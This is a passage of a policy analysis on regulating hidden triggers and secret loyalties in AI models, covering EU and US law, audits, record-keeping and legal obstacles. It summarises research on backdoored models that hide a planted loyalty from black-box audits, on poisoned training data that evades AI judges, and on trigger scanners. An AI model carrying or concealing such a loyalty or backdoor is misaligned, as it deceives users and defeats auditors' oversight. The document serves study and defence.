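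Staffing is another constraint. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The European Commission says informal technical dialogues with providers remain its first tool of choice, but these are less suited to a developer that is hiding something than to one that misunderstands a rule.

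### Testing the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if it is a model with systemic risk. It might do so after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the office.

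For a smaller model, the AI Office therefore has to explain why the developer's answers are insufficient, which is hard if they are false but look complete. It would probably need outside evidence of a problem. A company that builds products on the model could supply it, because such companies have a right to complain to the AI Office about a provider, according to Mondaq. For example, a shopping service that notices that the model favours the developer's products could prompt an investigation by complaining.

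Once the AI Office has grounds for testing a model, it can demand very broad access. The implementing regulation lists the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The AI Office can also ask to inspect and change the running model's internal state, and its access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help the AI Office confirm that the model under test is the one customers use.

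The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise, a developer hiding a secret loyalty in its model could see which politicians or countries the testers were asking about and work out how close they were to finding it.

Training data is not on the list. The list is open-ended, but it concerns access to the model, and the regulation refers to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation. A provider could argue that training data is not an element of the model. The AI Office's safer course would be to request the data as additional information under Article 91, if it could show that it needed the data to assess compliance. Nobody appears to have tested either argument.

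If the AI Office lacks the skills for a particular test, the Commission can appoint outside experts. It must first consider whether they have had contracts with this or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it finds a likely infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep the model off the market while it investigates. No public account suggests that the AI Office has yet used Article 92 to test a model.

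### Evaluators and auditors from outside

Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it. That detail comes from the Code of Practice, though Virkkunen told reporters that using external experts to test very capable models is an obligation under the Act.

Signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter must have independent external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks. They are excused if the model is at least as safe as an existing reference model, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Where appropriate, an evaluation team should see the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The team should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations and relevant information, which can include the model specification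 and training data.

This is enough access for a serious search, if the evaluators get it and somebody asks them to search. But the developer hires them and will normally ask about risks it has already identified. An evaluator hired to measure how much a model knows about viruses might come across a concealed safeguard, because the version with fewer mitigations would give much better answers. The same evaluator would have no reason to ask the model about a politician.

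California and New York require even less. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but neither state's law requires an audit. California lawmakers took up separate legislation on AI auditors in 2026.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires a yearly audit of whether the developer has followed its own procedures. The audit could reveal that an executive skipped a promised second approval for a training run, but it would be much less likely to reveal a covert loyalty installed with both approvals. If the developer never promised to look for covert loyalties, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed every procedure.

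### How well black-box audits work

In a black-box audit, the auditor tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran such audits on open models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that were secretly loyal to a particular politician. Each model behaved like an ordinary assistant except in a narrow kind of conversation, where it encouraged the user to take extreme action that would favour the politician.

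They used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer, so that it has to continue from there
- writing the start of its private planning notes
- making it continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

The tests were repeated with the auditor knowing more each time. At first, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Next, the auditor also knew that a model could have a secret loyalty, and then what kind of conversation would bring it out. No technique detected the loyalty at any stage. Each combination of model, technique and stage had only 30 responses, so zero detections in one combination is weak evidence, compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 11 per cent. But the published results cover seven models, with no detections in 3,150 responses.

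The auditor did slightly better when told the politician's name than when told the kind of conversation that triggered the behaviour. The best result was then 17 per cent, or five responses out of 30, when the auditor asked the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Many combinations still produced nothing. The name's advantage is surprising and may not hold for other loyalties. A trigger phrase, like the one in an ownership mark, would be different because anyone who knew it could type it in.

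Petri, an automated auditor that uses an AI model to hold long conversations with the model under test, also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it was given details of both the politician and the kind of conversation. When it had both, a human reader found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest ordinary model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, so an auditor who tested only the suspect model, with no ordinary model for comparison, could easily have accused an innocent developer.

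Comparing possible beneficiaries reduces this problem. When Lamerton and Roger ran the fixed techniques with full information and swapped in the names of four other politicians, the 7-billion-parameter model showed loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18 per cent of responses and to the others in 4 to 8 per cent. An auditor with a list of possible beneficiaries could therefore test each in turn, though the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 50 beneficiaries with 100 possible triggers, at 20 automated conversations per pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

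### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger got better results by inspecting training data. They sampled 100 conversations from each of three data sets, in which 12.5, 6.25 and about 3 per cent of conversations taught the planted loyalty, and had an AI model rate how concerning each conversation was. Of the conversations given the highest rating, five out of seven, three out of five and one out of three, respectively, did teach the loyalty. They point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation.

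Those counts are very small, and a developer's full training data would be much harder to search. In each sample, the AI model also gave its highest rating to two innocent conversations. At that rate, a data set of 100 million conversations would produce about two million false alarms. Random sampling wouldn't solve the problem either, because if only 250 of the 100 million conversations were planted, a sample of 100 would have about a one in 4,000 chance of including any.

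An auditor could narrow the search with the auditable records of training data's origin that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. For example, a few thousand conversations that an executive's office added late in training would deserve a closer look than a large set of public web pages. But Lamerton and Roger warn that careful attackers may be able to evade inspection altogether. They cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it, so a reviewer could read every example and find nothing suspicious.

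### Does access to the weights help?

Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box methods, which examine a model's weights or internal calculations. The best-known earlier evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim and didn't tell them what it was. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

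Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the exercise doesn't show which mattered more. The aim also affected many kinds of answer, so it offered more clues than a narrow loyalty would. Anthropic later tried an automated investigator on the same problem. It found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when it combined the results of many parallel investigations.

More recent results are mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) presents a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to a country. The models don't reveal the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that used another AI model to write many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator identify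 the hidden behaviour.

The apparent conflict between this result and Lamerton and Roger's can be explained by when the behaviours appear. Some of AuditBench's behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, can come up in ordinary conversation, so a wide range of prompts has a good chance of bringing them out. The same method would find much less evidence of a loyalty that appears only in one unusual kind of conversation. Product favouritism is closer to the first kind, so it should be easier to find.

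White-box methods look more promising for finding an access phrase or an ownership mark. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that searches a model for signs of a fixed trigger, partly by getting it to output fragments of the training examples that created the backdoor. They tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs a copy of the model, which the AI Office can demand but a customer usually can't. It also works best when the trigger produces a predictable response, as an ownership mark does, so it may work less well on an access phrase that unlocks a range of abilities.

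Other researchers have used a probe, a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity, to detect when a backdoor is active. Lamerton and Roger cite this work as a reason to expect more from white-box methods, but note that nobody knows whether a probe would work on a model trained to defeat such checks. Banerjee and Aarne consider both data auditing and model auditing significantly underdeveloped.

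### From small models to the largest

In all these experiments, researchers had deliberately altered the models, so somebody knew the right answer. Lamerton and Roger's largest model has 32 billion parameters and probably falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The state laws cover models that took much more computation to train.

The difference in size could make detection harder or easier. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test and hiding its loyalty. It could also act on the loyalty in more situations, which would give an auditor more chances to catch it. The loyalties that Lamerton and Roger studied were unusually narrow, and they didn't always appear even with the right politician and the right kind of conversation. A well-funded attacker could probably create one that appears more reliably. Auditors' tools are improving too, since auditors can use the latest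 models as investigators.

The experiments therefore can't give a detection rate for a frontier model, but they show that a clean result from a black-box audit is poor evidence that a model has no narrow loyalty. A developer that writes "outside evaluators found no hidden loyalty" should also state what access the evaluators had and what they looked for.

### Records worth keeping

An auditor has a much better chance with good records. The most useful are probably these:

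| Record | What an auditor could do with it | Does any of the four instruments require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with the source and approver of each batch | Search for planted examples, starting with unusual additions | Not the data itself; the EU requires descriptions of it |
| Internal model specification, including old versions | Compare what the developer intended with what the model does | The Code requires a specification in the Model Report; the state laws don't |
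| People and bodies with a possible interest in the model's behaviour | Test the likeliest beneficiaries first | No; New York collects only the names of large owners |
| Copies of the model from different stages of training | Find out when a behaviour first appeared | No |
| Results with and without safety mitigations | Notice a concealed safeguard | The Code requires the comparison; the state laws don't |

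Training data would help in more cases than any other evidence, because all five behaviours could leave traces in it. But none of the four instruments expressly requires a developer to keep the examples that taught a model a loyalty, so the developer could delete them soon after training. The AI Office can request only what exists, and if it later asked for the examples, the developer could truthfully answer that they were gone. The developer would still have to describe its data and main design choices accurately, but the AI Office would have little to check that description against.

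A record of who could benefit is harder to define, because an honest developer has no beneficiary to record and a dishonest one won't write down the name. But a developer could log everyone who asks it to change how the model treats a particular person, company or country, including those it refuses. An auditor would then have a short list of names to test.

Internal specifications are most useful to an auditor when they were never meant for publication. If a public document states that the model treats all politicians equally, and an internal one contains an instruction for trainers to protect a particular senator, the auditor can find the discrepancy by comparing the two, without a technical test. The AI Office could use Article 91 to request every internal document that describes how the model should behave, not only the version in the Model Report. The developer would have to hand over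 the internal document or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

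## What rule would close the gaps, and what speaks against it?

Any rule on hidden triggers has to define which ones count, because a language model has countless conditional behaviours and a duty to list them all would bury the few that matter. A workable definition might cover a conditional behaviour if:

- someone acting for the developer deliberately built it into the model
- users can't learn of it from the model's replies or from public documents
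- knowing about it could change what a reasonable user, customer or regulator decides.

Ordinary refusals don't meet the second condition because the user sees them. The ownership mark and thousands of small choices about tone don't meet the third. "Could change a decision" is vague, but SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements already requires developers to make a similar judgement. The definition leaves out accidental behaviours, which developers can find only by testing, such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1.

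### Guidance from the AI Office

The simplest change needs no new law. The AI Office could publish guidance stating that the model specification in a Model Report must list intended conditional behaviours.

Chan supplies much of the reasoning. He argues that signatories can't claim to have no intentions for their model, because the Code calls for a description of "how" they intend it to operate, without the qualifier "if available" that it uses elsewhere. He also suggests comparing the system prompts a signatory submits with those that outsiders have extracted from its products. His limit to behaviours that significantly affect systemic risk would keep the list short but usually leave out product favouritism.

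The AI Office can't remove that limit with guidance alone. If it told signatories to list commercial slants, they could reply that the Code's recitals tie the whole chapter to systemic risk. To cover favouritism, the Commission would do better to use its power to add an item to Annex XI for behaviours that a provider has trained into a model and hidden from users. The new item would also bind providers that never signed the Code, except those that qualify for the open-source exemption.

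### A signed statement

A senior officer could sign a statement that, after reasonable inquiry, the company knows of nobody who has trained the model to advance anyone's interests covertly. This targets the secret loyalty but does little about the other cases. The concealed safeguard, for example, protects the public and not a particular beneficiary, so the officer could truthfully sign without disclosing it.

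The wording would decide whether two of the other cases are covered. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* excludes a model that merely drops its restrictions when it reads a password. Under that definition, an access phrase for an intelligence agency is not a loyalty, even though the agency benefits. Product favouritism counts only if the developer can be a beneficiary. The statement should explicitly include developers, because a company's lawyers will otherwise assume they are excluded.

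A developer that has installed a secret loyalty will probably also sign a false denial, but the signature gives other people a reason to ask questions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. An AI company officer facing a similar penalty would want written assurances from the engineers who trained the model, so a conspirator would need more people to lie.

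The statement would also help an engineer who refuses to lie. A loyalty that only affects elections may not break any statute, so an engineer who reports it could be unprotected. If the law required the statement, a false one would be a violation that the engineer could report.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues more broadly that rules are worth having even if a determined person could evade them, because many people who might misuse AI to seize power are probably opportunists who would act only if it were easy. That is plausible for an executive tempted by a sudden advantage, but much less so for a foreign intelligence service. The report also notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so lawmakers might need to ban it separately.

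### File the trigger and publish its existence

Forethought recommends that AI companies always share model specifications with users. For high-stakes uses such as military work, it wants several trusted parties to receive the full specification and the public to receive a redacted one. Independent auditors would have enough access to check that the redactions are appropriate.

A rule on triggers could similarly require the developer to file a full description with an authority and publish a sentence saying that the trigger exists.

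This would work well for the access phrase, which stays secret even if everyone knows it exists. A register of such phrases would attract hackers, but the developer could file a hash instead of the phrase itself. If the phrase is long and random, nobody can work it out from the hash, but the authority can check whether a phrase that later leaks matches the hash. For product favouritism, the public sentence would reveal the whole behaviour, as intended.

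The concealed safeguard is the hard case, because a public notice would alert weapons builders as well as honest chemists. The rule could therefore let the authority delay the notice or make it less specific, provided the authority had read the full description first. The authority would then decide whether secrecy was necessary, which developers now decide for themselves in California and New York. A leak from the authority would still do harm, so only a few officials should have access to the description.

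### Keep the training records

The other rules depend on the developer describing its own conduct. A duty to keep training records would give an auditor something to check that description against.

Forethought wants auditors to have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and relevant logs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend cryptographically signed records of each saved version of a model, including its data sources and test results.

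A rule could naturally start with data, since Lamerton found that monitoring datasets could detect narrow loyalties that black-box audits mostly missed. But data alone may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it knew exactly how the attack worked. A reviewer might learn more from the script that generated such examples, or from the name of the person who ran it.

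Storing text would be cheap. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, the tokens would take up about 400 terabytes, which is very little for a frontier developer, though images and video would need far more. The legal problems are more serious. Opponents in a lawsuit could demand the records, and EU data protection law restricts how long companies may keep personal data.

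A narrower duty could cover only the data and code from post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. Those datasets are much smaller, and Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders usually can't alter them without access to the company's systems. This duty would therefore preserve much of the evidence against insiders at a much lower cost, but it would miss a trigger planted earlier in training.

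Assuming that developers obeyed them, the four rules would have these effects:

| Rule | Concealed safeguard | Ownership mark | Access phrase | Product favouritism | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | Described to the AI Office | Not covered | Described if it affects systemic risk | Usually not covered | Described if the company arranged it |
| Signed statement | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the wording includes favoured customers | Covered if the developer can be a beneficiary | Covered |
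| Filing and public notice | Filed, with a delayed or general notice | Not covered under the definition above | Filed, with a public notice | Filed and fully public | Filed, with a public notice that ends its secrecy |
| Training records | Evidence kept | Evidence kept | Evidence kept | Evidence kept | Evidence kept, unless an insider evades the controls |

The record-keeping duty covers all five cases because it applies regardless of a behaviour's purpose. But nobody learns anything from the records until an auditor reads them, so the duty works best alongside a rule requiring developers to answer direct questions.

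### Testing defences instead

Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary security frameworks, written by the US standards agency NIST, rather than a disclosure duty. The frameworks would give government buyers a benchmark while letting companies choose protections that suit their own risks.

They also want the government to organise simulated attacks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. They cite Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, as a precedent. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

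These exercises would show whether a spy or a rogue engineer could install a trigger, but not whether the company had installed one itself, as it has in most of the five test cases. They would be more useful against a loyalty that an executive arranged alone, if the attackers could play a chief executive who orders staff to skip a control.

The proposed frameworks include "model spec attestation", which would prove to users that a developer had trained a model on a particular specification. This could be stronger evidence than a signature, but the proof would have to cover all of training. Otherwise the developer could train the model on the published specification and add a loyalty afterwards.

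### What federal buyers ask for

The July 2025 US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" already restricts what developers may deliberately build into language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Like the definition at the start of this section, this rule depends on both intention and concealment.

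The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. Agencies must obtain at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card (a summary of how the vendor built and tested the product); resources for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency that needs more can ask about training, bias evaluations, the controls available to customers, and changes other companies have made to the model. The order lets vendors explain ideological judgements through system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

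A hidden loyalty to a politician would plainly break the order's rule on partisan judgements. Product favouritism is commercial, so it fits that rule poorly. But the order also requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, which arguably rules out both slanted product advice and the concealed safeguard's bad answers. A vendor that breaks the terms of its contract can lose it and have to pay to take its model out of service.

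The order is much weaker as a disclosure rule. Its four required items don't include a list of triggers, so a vendor could supply an accurate-looking model card that omits a loyalty trained into the model. Enforcing neutrality is also contentious, because any assessment of bias involves what Banerjee and Aarne call "subjective judgment" about what is neutral. An agency could avoid much of that argument by asking the vendor whether anyone had trained the model to favour a particular person, party or company.

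### Don't existing laws already ban this?

Some of the conduct is already illegal. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3 per cent for breaking the documentation duties.

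A model that covertly steers voters might well break this ban, but one that steers shoppers towards a slightly worse toaster probably doesn't, because the harm is too small. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers the shopping case better, since it bans misleading omissions that affect what consumers buy and doesn't require significant harm. It doesn't protect voters or companies that buy software. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, as do state laws like the one California is using against OpenAI.

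These bans reduce the need for new penalties, but not the need for disclosure, because an authority can't punish a deception nobody has noticed. A secret loyalty may also lie dormant for a year after release. During that year there might be no deception that these laws recognise, but a duty to disclose would apply from the first day.

The bans also create a problem for the concealed safeguard, which deceives users on purpose. A company that sells a model as a reliable chemistry assistant could be misleading its honest customers. Filing the safeguard with an AI regulator wouldn't protect the company from a consumer authority unless the law said so.

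### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. The main test is xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

AB 2013 comes closer than SB 53 to requiring disclosure of triggers. The ruling quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and the purpose of any changes to the data. A developer that trained its model on slanted shopping conversations would have to account for them somehow, though "to improve shopping advice" might be enough in a high-level summary.

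Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome of such cases can depend on which of three tests a court applies:

- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive it.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
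- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows the government to require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between models, and he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test but had not shown that it was likely to.

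xAI appealed. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws too. The judges "appeared skeptical" of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. Even a win for California would leave the main case undecided, because the appeal concerns only the temporary block.

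Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on contested subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring companies to describe their models' political bias would invite a similar challenge. It would be much easier to defend a law requiring a company to state whether anyone acting for it has trained the model to favour a political candidate without telling users, although the company could still argue that the subject is controversial.

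A rule requiring developers to disclose product favouritism should be even easier to defend. Some judges would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech, and a notice that apparently neutral advice favours the developer's products would qualify even under that limit.

Keeping a filing confidential doesn't remove the First Amendment problem. The appeals court also blocked a California law requiring online companies to assess the risks their products posed to children, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential. The court objected to making companies give opinions about harmful content. A factual question about what a developer trained a model to do would avoid that objection.

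### Trade secrets

xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation. Its motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, called the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had not identified its own secrets specifically enough.

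If the rule let the authority publish only that a trigger exists, most developers would lose little of commercial value. Legislators would still need to specify in advance what the authority may publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company that submits data knowing the government may disclose it can't later claim a taking. But disclosure can be a taking if the government promised confidentiality.

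### Federal preemption

Even if a state rule on triggers survived these challenges, federal law could override it. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt existing and future state AI laws, according to CSIS.

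An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress had passed no law displacing SB 53 or RAISE by the end of November 2026. In 2025, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. However, the pending FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding risk transparency obligations, which could block a new state duty to disclose triggers that contribute to catastrophic risk.

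The federal government has shown more interest in safety since Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS reports that a federal centre now has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. Its evaluators could ask about hidden loyalties, but the agreements are voluntary.

States may have more freedom as customers. Under the December order, the federal proposal should not call for overriding state laws on the states' own AI purchases. California or New York could therefore require the signed statement in their contracts. If a vendor sold the state the same model it sells to everyone else, the statement would cover the public's version too.
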